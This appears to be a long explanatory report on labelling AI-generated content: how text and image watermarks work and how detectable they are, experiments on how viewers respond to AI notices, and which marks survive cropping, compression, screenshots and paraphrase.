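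These tests would detect a general decline in quality, but a thumbs-up reveals little about whether a sentence has exactly the right word. Precise wording was the issue in August 2026, when Anthropic said that future Claude models would watermark their text. The technology writer John Gruber attacked the plan on his blog, Daring Fireball, in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). His main argument, quoted in Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), was that a writing tool must not "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about a text's origin. He also complained that Anthropic's first help page did not explain how the marks would work. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also describes "a meaningful trade-off" for writers who care about precision.

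Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains that the watermark changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between words. When "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, a random number decides between them with or without the watermark. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is just as random, but someone who knows pi could later work out that the players had used it.

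This is a good answer to the charge that the watermark makes Claude choose worse words, because Claude's word choice is partly random even without the watermark. But it depends on Claude using the non-distorting form. Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of randomness, which fits that form, but it has not published its settings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Anthropic also has not released matching outputs with and without the mark.

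Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one marked answer and two unmarked ones, the second to show how much answers vary without the mark. The marked text was 0.3% less surprising to a third model, and lower surprise is a common rough sign of fluency. An AI judge preferred the marked answer in 50.1% of comparisons for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half. On prose, the mark had no more effect on these measures than generating another answer without it.

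On 364 programming problems, 61.8% of Gemma's marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of its unmarked ones. For Llama, 60.7% of marked programs and 63.8% of unmarked ones passed, a difference of about three percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A plausible reason is that non-distortion holds on average over keys, so a test with one key on a limited set of problems can come out slightly better or worse.

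No experiment can meet Gruber's standard, because no test can rule out the loss of an iota. The evidence so far does not show that non-distorting watermarks make prose worse. They do reduce variety, though, and a novelist who asks for twenty versions of a sentence might notice.

### Why short, factual and fixed text has little room for a mark

A text watermark works only where the model has more than one plausible next word. In one round of SynthID-Text, the winner's expected score is 0.5 + (1 − *c*)/4, where *c* is the probability that two draws produce the same word. For the river example, *c* is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the expected score is 0.675. If one word has a 99% probability, *c* is about 0.98, and the expected score is only 0.505. The signal per word is then about 35 times weaker. Because evidence grows with the square root of length, the detector would need more than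 a thousand times as many words to reach the same confidence.

Factual text often leaves the model little choice of words, and so little room for a mark. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Newton's *Principia* can only continue with "Mathematica". OpenAI's example is the answer to a mathematics problem. Text that the model copies has no room for a mark. If a person asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the mark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. If Claude translates the essay, however, the translation carries a full watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

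Code is hard to watermark because it is predictable and the samples are often short. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the mark, and the detector could barely tell marked code from unmarked code. These results give less support to the complaint that watermarks ruin code than to the worry that watermarking often leaves code effectively unmarked.

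According to OpenAI, the EU's Code of Practice exempts code snippets and text below 200 tokens. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The rates were substantially lower for mathematics. Nemecek and colleagues found detection rates of only 39% at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, but they used open models and the simple average score.

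Detection improves gradually with length, with no sudden change at 200 tokens. If the square-root rule held exactly, OpenAI's figure of 80% would fall to a little under half at 100 tokens and below a quarter at 50. This estimate is rough, as the same rule predicts 98% at 400 tokens and the measured figure is 95%. But it shows that a lower threshold would have obliged providers to mark text that their own detectors would mostly miss. A study for the European Commission (2026) counts consistent performance across different purposes and subjects as part of a technique's reliability. A single threshold cannot ensure that, because 200 tokens of psychology and 200 tokens of algebra give the detector very different amounts of evidence.

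### What Claude and ChatGPT do

Gemini has used SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of the same method with its own key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide, in Claude's own apps, its API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said in August that it had no durable way to limit the watermark to the EU. Nemecek and colleagues note that users cannot turn it off.

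Anthropic's list of models with the watermark includes the newest, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and older ones such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 3. On some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the word choices are. Detection is still in private preview for eligible organisations.

Anthropic says that neither the mark nor its key identifies users. The published SynthID-Text method carries no payload, which supports this. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key fits. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it does this or uses a single shared key. Nemecek and colleagues present this as a gap in verification and offer no evidence that Anthropic gives customers different keys.

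OpenAI built a text watermark years ago. In 2024 it said it had not released it, partly because the mark was easy to remove and because, at scale, even a low false-positive rate would mean a lot of text was wrongly flagged. It changed course in response to the AI Act. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, introduced its method, textGrain. ChatGPT now marks its text in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch the mark on. Only approved organisations can use the text detector.

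TextGrain uses several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average to the original. Suppose the model gives "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%. One version could give them 80% and 20%, and another 40% and 60%. The key decides which version to use, and the model makes a fresh random choice from it. The detector checks whether words made more likely by the key appear in the text more often than chance would explain.

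The fresh random choice is the main difference from computer scientist Scott Aaronson's earlier method, which Anthropic credits with starting this family of watermarks. In Aaronson's method, the key alone determines the next token, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. OpenAI wanted more control over the balance between detection and variety. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes this control as an entropy budget, a limit on how much of the randomness in each choice the key may use.

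A watermark that preserves more of the model's variety gives less evidence for detection. *TextSeal2* (2026), which proposes a rival method, proves that no non-distorting watermark can yield more evidence per token than the randomness its key removes. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that the loss of evidence is greatest for predictable text. In an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, Aaronson's method can in principle work when the model gives only about 0.01% of the probability to tokens other than its first choice, while textGrain needs about 1%. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are rough. The researchers attribute the difference to textGrain's small, fixed number of adjusted versions, because a toy method with the same entropy budget does better.

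OpenAI also tested textGrain in all 24 official EU languages, using translations of the same 500 prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. OpenAI strengthened the mark for languages where detection was below 60%. Given the entropy budget, this would make answers in those languages somewhat less varied.

In OpenAI's quality tests, its Astra model's scores with and without the mark differed by no more than they normally do between runs. Earlier tests in ChatGPT showed no change in thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also reports that textGrain detected a similar or higher share of marked texts than SynthID-Text. Dao and colleagues rebuilt the detector from OpenAI's technical report and found an average false-positive rate of 1.00% against a target of 1%, but on the worst collection 4.5% of keys had a rate above 1.5%.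 With the stricter threshold, none did, and the detector still found 99.9% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. OpenAI could therefore make false accusations much rarer for long texts and still detect almost as many marked ones.

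## What do notices do to the people who see or hear them?

OpenAI can measure how often its detector finds a watermark, but it is harder to find out how many readers see the icon on a news site's picture of the flooded bridge, or what they conclude from it. Researchers have to show people a notice and ask them about it. Nearly all have done so in online surveys or laboratories, where participants look at each item more carefully than they would in a feed.

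### Do people see them?

Platforms have the best data on how people respond to notices but publish little of it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that from 1 to 29 October 2024, Facebook recorded over 380 billion views of its "AI info" notice and over 26 million actions on it, which presumably means taps. Instagram recorded over a trillion views and 60 million actions. On both services, that is about one action for every 15,000 views.

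Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School takes Meta's figures to show that only about 0.006% of users engaged with the notices. But that figure is the ratio of actions to views. Users probably each saw many notices that month, so the share who tapped at least one is likely much higher. The counts also don't measure how many people noticed the labels. A viewer may read "AI info" without wanting to tap it, and a view may mean only that the words were somewhere on the screen.

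Poor placement makes some notices easy to miss. In 2025, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that creators' own disclosures on TikTok often sat in a long list of hashtags. Instagram often hid its official notice behind a second click in the app and did not show it on its website. Wessel argues that such designs let platforms meet transparency rules without making it likely that anyone sees the notice. In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would make its notices more prominent by moving them to just below the player, and onto the video itself in Shorts, its short-video format.

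People may not read a notice even when they are told to. For *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people on a research campus to read short news articles, and told them to read the notice at the top of the page first. Six of the 40 later admitted that they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. The researchers reasonably excluded these six from the analysis, since they wanted to measure the effect of notices that people had read. But a platform can't exclude users who miss a notice, and its users haven't been told to read it.

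A notice may also affect people without catching their eye. In an experiment with pictures of faces, reported in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), notices did not reliably change how quickly people first looked, but did affect how they viewed the faces afterwards.

The best evidence on the size of notices comes from warnings that fact-checkers put on false headlines. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, describes two experiments that Pennycook and colleagues published in 2020. The warnings lowered belief in the headlines in both experiments, but more in the second, where they were larger and more conspicuous. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed.

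Before the EU published its icons, the European Commission tested several designs on people in a number of member states. All the designs scored well on noticeability, but those that included a word such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. Respondents said that explicit text left less doubt about what they were looking at. This is why the EU's icons spell out "generated" or "modified", though there is also a plain one to which deployers can add their own text. The Code of Practice says the study will be published but gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. The tests are a good reason to prefer words to a bare symbol, but they do not show how many readers of the news site would see either.

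There is much less evidence on how long notices should last and how well spoken ones work. The Code calls for a notice to stay visible long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions, and to reappear after interruptions such as advertising breaks. China's two-second minimum for video is more precise. These rules are sensible, but experiments with still pictures and articles cannot show whether two seconds is enough, since participants can look for as long as they like. A spoken notice at the start of a recording is hard to ignore, but people who tune in later or receive a clip from the middle won't hear it. The Code therefore calls for reminders at intervals in long recordings. The EU has not yet developed an audio version of its icon.

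### What do people take them to mean?

Notices usually convey their basic message. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues showed social media posts to 911 people, who were randomly assigned to see one of ten notice designs or no notice. People who saw a notice were significantly more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content. Their trust in the notice itself varied with its design.

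"AI-generated" is the wording with the most research behind it. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose it because an earlier experiment in the United States, Mexico and Brazil had found that it conveyed something about the origin of content without implying deception. But people may overestimate AI's role when they see it. In a 2024 experiment summarised by Prajod and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found that an AI notice made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. They attributed this to readers assuming that AI had written the whole article.

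Some creators don't disclose their use of AI for this reason. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed a maker of finance and economics posts who used AI to adapt magazine pictures to a layout. The creator had not disclosed the edits, considered them minor, and feared that viewers would assume the whole post was made by AI and scroll past. This is only one interview, but the fear matches what Altay and Gilardi measured.

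Meta first used the label "Made with AI" and hurriedly changed it to "AI info" after people complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording is safer for Meta because it is so vague, but viewers cannot tell from it whether a picture was generated or modified with AI. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 760 people and simulated posts from TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. In these experiments, ambiguous notices made people more inclined to avoid the content than clear notices or none. The experiments may not have tested "AI info", so this is indirect evidence against it.

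"Modified" tells viewers part of what they want to know, and the Commission's tests support it. "Manipulated" sounds similar but implies wrongdoing. Researchers group it with "misleading" and "false" as harm-based wording, which warns of deception, whereas "AI-generated" and "modified" are process-based and describe how someone made the content. An honest illustrator could accept a process-based label on a picture but would be unlikely to accept a harm-based one.

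In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested notices with three levels of detail on 105 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each participant saw six AI-made pictures, two with each notice, and two real photographs with no notice. The shortest notice said only that someone had made the picture with generative AI tools. The middle one added a description of the picture and the name of the model, and the longest added a caution that such pictures may not represent real events.

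Participants preferred the longest notice. On five-point scales, they rated it about 0.7 points clearer than the shortest, 1.1 points more informative, 1.0 more helpful and 0.5 more trustworthy. They also rated it clearer and more informative than the middle-length notice, but not significantly more helpful or trustworthy. The amount of detail had no significant effect on how believable they found the pictures or on whether they would like, share or comment on them. What the pictures showed mattered more, as participants found mountains, animals and portraits about 0.4 points more believable than protests, police and robot troops.

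All the AI-made pictures carried a notice, so the experiment compares amounts of detail and cannot show whether a notice is better than none. It also required people to look. On a phone, the longest text would either cover much of the picture or appear only after a tap, and Meta's counts suggest that very few people would tap.

The eye-tracking experiment by Prajod and colleagues also compared short and long notices. The 34 people left in the analysis first read articles without a notice, then articles with either one line or a full paragraph about how AI had helped. People's eyes rested longer on the page and moved around it more with the one-line notice, especially when AI had only edited the article, but not with the paragraph. Pupil size, a sign of mental effort, and participants' own ratings of effort were about the same in all conditions.

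Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short notice raises a question it doesn't answer, so readers search the text for clues. This is plausible, but their one-line notice for edited articles was unclear: it said that AI had served to "add an extra layer to the editing process". A short, clear sentence might not have had this effect. The measurements also covered the whole page, so they do not show where readers did the extra looking.

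LeeYouk describes an experiment with news articles in which detailed notices led people to check sources more often but lowered their trust and their willingness to subscribe. Yet in interviews, the same participants strongly preferred detailed notices, or short ones that open to show more.

### Do they change what people believe?

Notices on pictures of events that never happened lower belief in those events, as they should. In December 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed Americans made-up Facebook posts with misleading pictures. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the notice "AI-generated" lowered belief in the events shown by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27, though the margins of error overlap.

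Pawelczyk and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Germany in April 2025, showing Instagram-style posts to 877 Instagram users. Each participant saw six real news photographs and six pictures that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In two of the three groups, three of the AI pictures carried a notice. The researchers then asked whether the event in each picture had taken place. The notice "AI-generated" lowered belief by 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, or 0.27 standard deviations, about twice the American effect.

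In the third group, the notice was "Misleading", and its effect was almost identical, at 0.28. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that people treat any notice as a general signal to be careful. A simpler explanation is that both groups read under the heading that the post contained AI-generated media, and the "Misleading" notice added only that it might mislead. The experiment therefore does not contradict the American finding that "Manipulated" works better, since that is a stronger word.

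Neither experiment included a true claim with an AI-made picture, such as the bridge captioned as a forecast, so neither can show whether notices improve people's judgement or just make them doubt everything that carries one. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these effects.

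Researchers showed 1,354 people from the United States and the EU the same 24 posts, six of each of four kinds, and asked whether they believed the claim in each. A control group saw no notices. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI-made picture. For another group, a third of the notices were wrong, so some AI-made pictures had none and some human-made pictures had one. The researchers found too few real examples of true claims with AI-made pictures, so they wrote their own by changing the captions of false posts.

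A study tested three hypotheses. Notices might make people more careful about every post, or only about posts that carried one. In both cases, people would give more correct answers. Or people might use the notice as a shortcut, believing claims without one and disbelieving claims with one. The results fitted the shortcut hypothesis best.

| Claim and picture | Example | Correct answers with notices in use |
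|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | About 3 points more |
| True claim, AI picture | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | About 5 points fewer |
| False claim, human-made picture | An unknown species has appeared in Chernobyl | About 3 points fewer |
| True claim, human-made picture | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No significant change |

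Höltervennhoff and colleagues report the first change directly, as a rise from 82.1% to 84.9%. The other figures are approximate and follow from the odds ratios in their statistical model. All of them combine the group that got correct notices with the group that got some wrong ones.

Overall, notices made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this with a sensitivity score, which is zero for someone who guesses and does not depend on a person's tendency to believe or doubt. The score was 0.47 without notices and 0.41 with them. For someone with no such tendency, these scores would mean roughly 59% and 58% correct answers. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that notices did not help. The effects on the separate kinds of post are much more certain.

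The experiment probably made people more suspicious than usual, because their task was to identify false claims and half of the claims were false. Participants in all groups tended to doubt claims, and they disbelieved most of the true ones even without notices. The drop for true claims with AI pictures may also depend partly on the captions the researchers wrote.

The evidence for text is similar. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether an AI notice lowers the perceived accuracy of an article, and many used volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment with a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw a notice on the article. The notice lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects.

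People who believe a post less do not necessarily share it less. LeeYouk reports that in an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, a notice that only disclosed AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Notices that warned of deception were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Gamage and colleagues found no significant change in liking, commenting or sharing. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment in which political messages were still persuasive even though people correctly recognised that AI had written them.

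### What does honest work lose?

Notices harm makers of true or harmless content, who have deceived no one. The five-point loss for true claims with AI pictures is one example, and other losses are larger. LeeYouk summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, who found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. This was true whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose would not remove the penalty.

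The losses were even greater for posts by companies and influencers. Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer showed almost 700 people identical posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen reports how much emotional engagement fell compared with the posts labelled as human-made.

| Kind of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as an influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
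| Informative, such as a product's features | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

These figures seem to contradict Gamage and colleagues, who found no significant effect on engagement, but the comparison groups differ. Gamage and colleagues compared notices with no notice at all. In the Copenhagen experiments, the other posts carried a notice of human origin, which may have made them more attractive and so explain part of the 46-point difference. Feeds rarely carry notices of human origin, so the difference there is probably smaller.

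The Copenhagen researchers also varied when people saw the notice. For emotional posts that AI had only enhanced, showing it after the post reduced the penalty by about 13 points. For fully generated posts, the timing made no difference. A late notice would help some honest creators, but the AI Act requires the information by the time of first exposure. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) offers a reason for the penalty, based on research on art. Without notices, people tend to assume that humans made the works they like, even when AI made them. A later notice contradicts that assumption, and earlier research found that disclosing AI authorship at this point lowers people's evaluation of a work.

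Explaining why AI was used can reduce the loss of trust. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which news organisations gave reasons for using AI pictures. People reacted better when the reason was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money or when they saw only a plain notice, but they still trusted the organisations less than if the organisations had used photographs. LeeYouk also built a prototype feed in which creators explain which parts of a picture AI changed and why, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. The viewers used the explanations to judge whether to trust a creator, but they did not always believe what a picture showed, even when they approved of the explanation. That seems right, since a person can be entirely open about how they made a misleading picture.

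Notices can benefit some content. The research consortium AlgoSoc cites work on AI-made video parodies, including political satire, in which a notice helped people understand the joke and enjoy it more. Viewers of satire need to know that the scene is invented, whereas knowing this about an influencer's sunset spoils the effect.

### What happens to content without a notice?

Senator Becker worried that people would infer that content without a notice must be authentic. Researchers studying fact-checking were the first to find this inference. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines lowered belief in those headlines by 3.2 points out of 100. The warnings also raised belief in headlines without a warning by 1.1 points, which the researchers called the implied truth effect.

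Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI notices. People who had notices in their feed rated the pictures without one as more authentic, by 1.9 points out of 100 or 0.057 standard deviations. This is about a fifth of a notice's effect on the picture that carried it. The rise was 2.4 points for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and 1.1 points for AI pictures without a notice, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differ.

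If the rise does come mainly from real photographs, it is partly good news, because people were right to believe them more. But the researchers' photographs showed real events. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also used human-made pictures with false captions, and there the inference misled people. Those in the groups with notices were about three points more likely to believe the false claims. In the case of the bridge, a notice on the AI picture might make readers more willing to believe the post with the real photograph of a flood in another country.

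Altay and Gilardi did not find an effect of this kind for headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures and text may work differently. They also suggest that their own result may have occurred because people assume the platform puts a notice on everything false, or because the notices draw attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, quotes Höltervennhoff's summary that people "become more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". This differs slightly from the survey data, in which the overall tendency to doubt was about the same with and without notices, so people seem to have moved their suspicion from one set of posts to another.

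People make the inference even though they do not trust the system behind the notices. In the group where every notice was correct, 67.3% of participants thought they had seen AI pictures without a notice, and 48.9% thought they had seen human-made pictures with one. These figures are probably too high, because the question suggested that errors existed. Even so, 75.7% of those who saw notices wanted them on real platforms.

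Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that a notice describes where content came from, not whether it is true. This would cost little and may help, but the evidence from fact-checking is discouraging. According to the paper on the face experiment, the implied truth effect persisted when participants were told which items carried warnings. Nobody has yet shown that an explanation works better for AI notices.

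The same researchers also describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A feed in which some pictures carry notices is such a mixture, and viewers will probably compare the two kinds.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many AI pictures carry no notice. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms and found that only 169, about a third, received a correct notice. Suppose a feed contains 100 AI fakes and 33 of them carry a notice. With the effects that Pawelczyk and colleagues measured, belief would fall by about 9 points for each of the 33 and rise by about 1 point for each of the other 67. The falls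 would total about 300 points and the rises about 70, so putting notices on only a third of fakes would still reduce belief in fakes overall.

This estimate favours notices in two ways. It leaves out misleading photographs made without AI, and it treats the 67 as a random selection. People who set out to deceive others have the most reason to avoid a notice and the most to gain when viewers take its absence as a sign of authenticity, so the fakes without notices probably include many of the most harmful ones.

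### How far do the results apply to a real feed?

As of late 2026, no published field experiment appears to have randomly added AI notices to users' feeds on a live platform. The results come from mock feeds and survey pages, and several features of these settings affect the size of the effects.

The clearest difference between the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues and ordinary social media use is attention. Participants took a median of ten minutes over 26 posts and a questionnaire, or up to 23 seconds per post. The questions appeared next to each post after a short delay, so that people would look at the post first. Social media users typically spend a few seconds on a post, and nobody asks them afterwards whether they believed it. If only one user in three paid attention to a notice, and it had no effect on the others, its average effect on belief would be a third of the measured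 effect.

Attention could also work in the opposite direction. A person in a hurry needs a shortcut more than one with 23 seconds to think, so people who do see a notice may rely on it more heavily. Surveys also last minutes, while people use platforms for years. Chen and colleagues point out that warnings may lose their effect as people get used to them. But each correct notice a person sees could also strengthen their belief that pictures without one are authentic. A one-off survey cannot show which of these happens.

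The effect was larger in Germany than in the United States, which might reflect growing awareness of AI in the sixteen months between the experiments, national differences or the inclusion of real photographs in the German one. The results point in the same direction, so it is fairly safe to assume that notices lower belief in the pictures that carry them, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Participants came mostly from online panels or universities, and the average age in the German sample was 31.

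Researchers could test notices in conditions closer to a real feed. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes studies that use a platform's ordinary functions, such as posts and advertisements, without the company's help. A researcher could post the same AI picture with and without a disclosure and compare the reactions. But the platform's algorithm might show the two versions to different kinds of people. A mock feed avoids this problem, though *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) warns that people may behave differently on a custom platform because they know that researchers are watching. It recommends changing participants' feeds on the real platform in real time, and gives practical advice for doing so without the company's involvement. Researchers could use this approach to add notices to some people's feeds and hide them from others.

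Platforms could test the effects of notices far more easily than outside researchers, because they control where the notices appear and record what users do next. When YouTube moved its notices in 2026, it could have shown the new position to a random half of its viewers first and compared how many in each half shared or reported the videos.

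## What survives cropping, re-encoding, screenshots and paraphrase?

In the experiments on notices, researchers showed people the notice directly. Outside an experiment, a newsletter may crop the editor's picture of the flooded bridge, a messaging app may compress it, and a reader may take a screenshot of the result. The label can be lost along the way even if nobody is trying to hide where the picture came from.

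The European Commission's Code of Practice calls on providers to make their marks and detectors withstand a list of common operations. These include compression, which leaves everything in place; cropping and paraphrase, which move or replace parts of the content; and filming a screen. The Code sets no detection rate for any of them and limits the commitment to what is technically feasible. A provider's marks are also assessed together, so losing the signed metadata in a screenshot is acceptable as long as a detector can still read the watermark.

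Eight of the ten rows below come from the Code's list. The other two, clipping a video and pasting text, are included because people do both often. The entries apply to ordinary software without C2PA support and to people who are not trying to remove a notice or mark. Someone determined to remove one can usually do so.

| Operation | Notice in the content | Notice in the interface | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
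|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Stays, as part of the picture or sound | Disappears once the copy leaves the page | Usually disappears, because the program writes a new file; a copied record fails the hash check | Usually survives, though compression discards some of the faint detail that carries it | Usually survives, because the overall appearance hardly changes |
| Change of format | Stays, unless the new format drops it (a GIF has no sound) | Disappears with the page | Usually disappears, because the converter does not carry the record over | Usually survives, because the content stays nearly the same | Usually survives, for the same reason |
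| Resizing | Stays, but may become too small to read | Disappears with the page | Disappears or fails, because the pixels change | Usually survives, because many detectors rescale the picture first | Usually survives, for the same reason |
| Cropping | Disappears if the crop removes that corner | Disappears with the page | Disappears or fails, because the pixels change | Depends on the method, because the pattern is no longer where the detector expects it | Simple methods fail, and trained ones often succeed |
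| Screenshot | Stays if it was on the screen | Stays if it is inside the captured area | Disappears, because a screenshot copies only pixels | Often survives if the picture fills the screenshot, and usually fails if it fills only part | The same |
| Filming a screen | Stays if legible or audible | Stays if it is in the shot | Disappears, because the camera makes its own file | Uncertain, because angle, blur and noise both weaken and displace it | Uncertain; methods differ widely |
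| Clipping a video | Stays only if it appears during the clip | Disappears with the page | Disappears or fails, because the clip is a new file | Survives in the remaining frames, with less evidence | Survives if the method compares short segments |
| Copying and pasting text | Stays only if the person selects it | Disappears with the page | Disappears with the file; a record in invisible characters fails if someone copies only part | Stays in the words, but an excerpt gives less evidence | A log still matches if the excerpt is long enough |
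| Paraphrase | Stays only if the writer keeps it | Disappears with the page | Fails, because the wording changes | Weakens with each replaced word, and a full rewrite removes it | A log of exact wording fails |
| Translation | Stays only if the translator includes it | May stay if a browser translates the whole page | Fails, because the wording changes | Disappears, though the translating system may add its own | A log of exact wording fails |

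The entries on notices are inferred from where a notice sits, and there seem to be no published measurements of how often real crops and clips remove one. The entries on watermarks and fingerprints rest mainly on experiments with images, sound and video. There are far fewer measurements for edited text.

### How records and labels get lost

When a program saves a smaller copy of the bridge picture, it decodes the old file into pixels, changes them and writes a new file. The program may leave out the C2PA record, and if it copies the record unchanged, the record fails the hash check. A screenshot also loses the record, because the phone copies what is on its display and never opens the picture's file. OpenAI and Anthropic warn that format conversion and screenshots can remove a file's metadata.

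A SynthID watermark can survive an upload that removes an image's metadata. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 OpenAI-made images that people had posted on X and 200 real photographs. None of them had C2PA metadata, since X removes metadata on upload, but 36 of the AI-made images (18%) had a SynthID watermark. None of the photographs did. The 18% is not the watermark's survival rate, because most of the AI-made images date from before OpenAI added the watermark.

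*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes signed metadata as ideal for well-intentioned people who want to disclose a file's origin. But if someone later handles the file with a program that doesn't preserve it, the metadata is lost. The report suggests that editing tools and social platforms should preserve these records, which would prevent most of the losses in the metadata column, except those from screenshots and filming.

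A notice inside the picture doesn't depend on such cooperation, but it is easy to crop out. Suppose the editor puts "AI-generated" along the bottom edge of the bridge picture, at the minimum height in China's standard, 5% of the shortest side. Trimming 5% from every edge would remove the label completely, and most viewers would not notice anything missing. In a thumbnail 150 pixels high, the same label would be seven or eight pixels high and barely legible. Designers put labels in corners to keep them out of the way, but cropping often removes labels placed there.

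Videos can also lose visible labels when people crop or trim them. Cropping a widescreen video to a vertical one for phones keeps only the middle third of the width, so an icon in any corner disappears. An icon nearer the middle would survive but cover the action. A two-second notice at the start is missing from any clip that starts after it.

Repeating a spoken notice makes it more likely to survive cropping. If a recording has a three-second notice every 30 seconds, a random 15-second clip has a 40% chance of containing a complete one, because the notice has to begin in the first 12 seconds of the clip. Any clip of 33 seconds or more contains at least one complete notice. People often share shorter clips than that, so only very frequent notices would reach most listeners.

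Saving a picture normally does not save a notice shown in the interface around it. A screenshot of the whole post destroys all the metadata but keeps the notice, the one signal people can read, as part of the new picture. If the reader crops the screenshot to the original picture, the notice is lost too.

### A weaker pattern or a displaced one

Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) explain in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* that edits damage an image watermark in two ways. Compression weakens the signal. JPEG, for example, stores small blocks of a picture as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns, and saves space by discarding faint fine detail. An invisible watermark is easiest to hide in that same detail, so a provider can make it more robust to compression only by strengthening it, which risks making it visible. Cropping and rotation may not weaken the signal, but they move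 it away from where the detector looks.

The simple watermark in the million-pixel bridge picture stood out by 100 standard deviations. Cropping the picture to half its width and half its height leaves 250,000 pixels, and the watermark still stands out by 50 standard deviations, far more than the detector needs. But the detector must line up its pluses and minuses with the right pixels. If it is off by a single pixel, its pattern no longer matches the picture and the signal vanishes. For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the detector could try all 251,000 possible positions of the crop. If someone has also resized the crop by an unknown amount, the detector would have to repeat the search at every plausible scale.

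Modern detectors avoid much of this search. Many first scale every picture to a fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels for Adobe's TrustMark. This undoes ordinary resizing but makes cropping more damaging, because the remaining part of the picture is stretched to fill the square and the pattern no longer lines up.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 25 versions of openly available image watermarks on 85 pictures. Every version that met their minimum standard survived JPEG compression at quality 50, shrinking to half size, mild blur and changes in brightness. The methods differed more in how well they survived cropping. For this test, the researchers kept the central quarter of each picture's area (half of each side) and measured the share of the hidden message's bits that the detector read correctly,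 where guessing would give 50%.

- Meta's Watermark Anything: 96%
- PixelSeal, at a strength chosen to keep it hard to see: 83%
- TrustMark: about 51%
- Meta's Video Seal, used on still images: 50%

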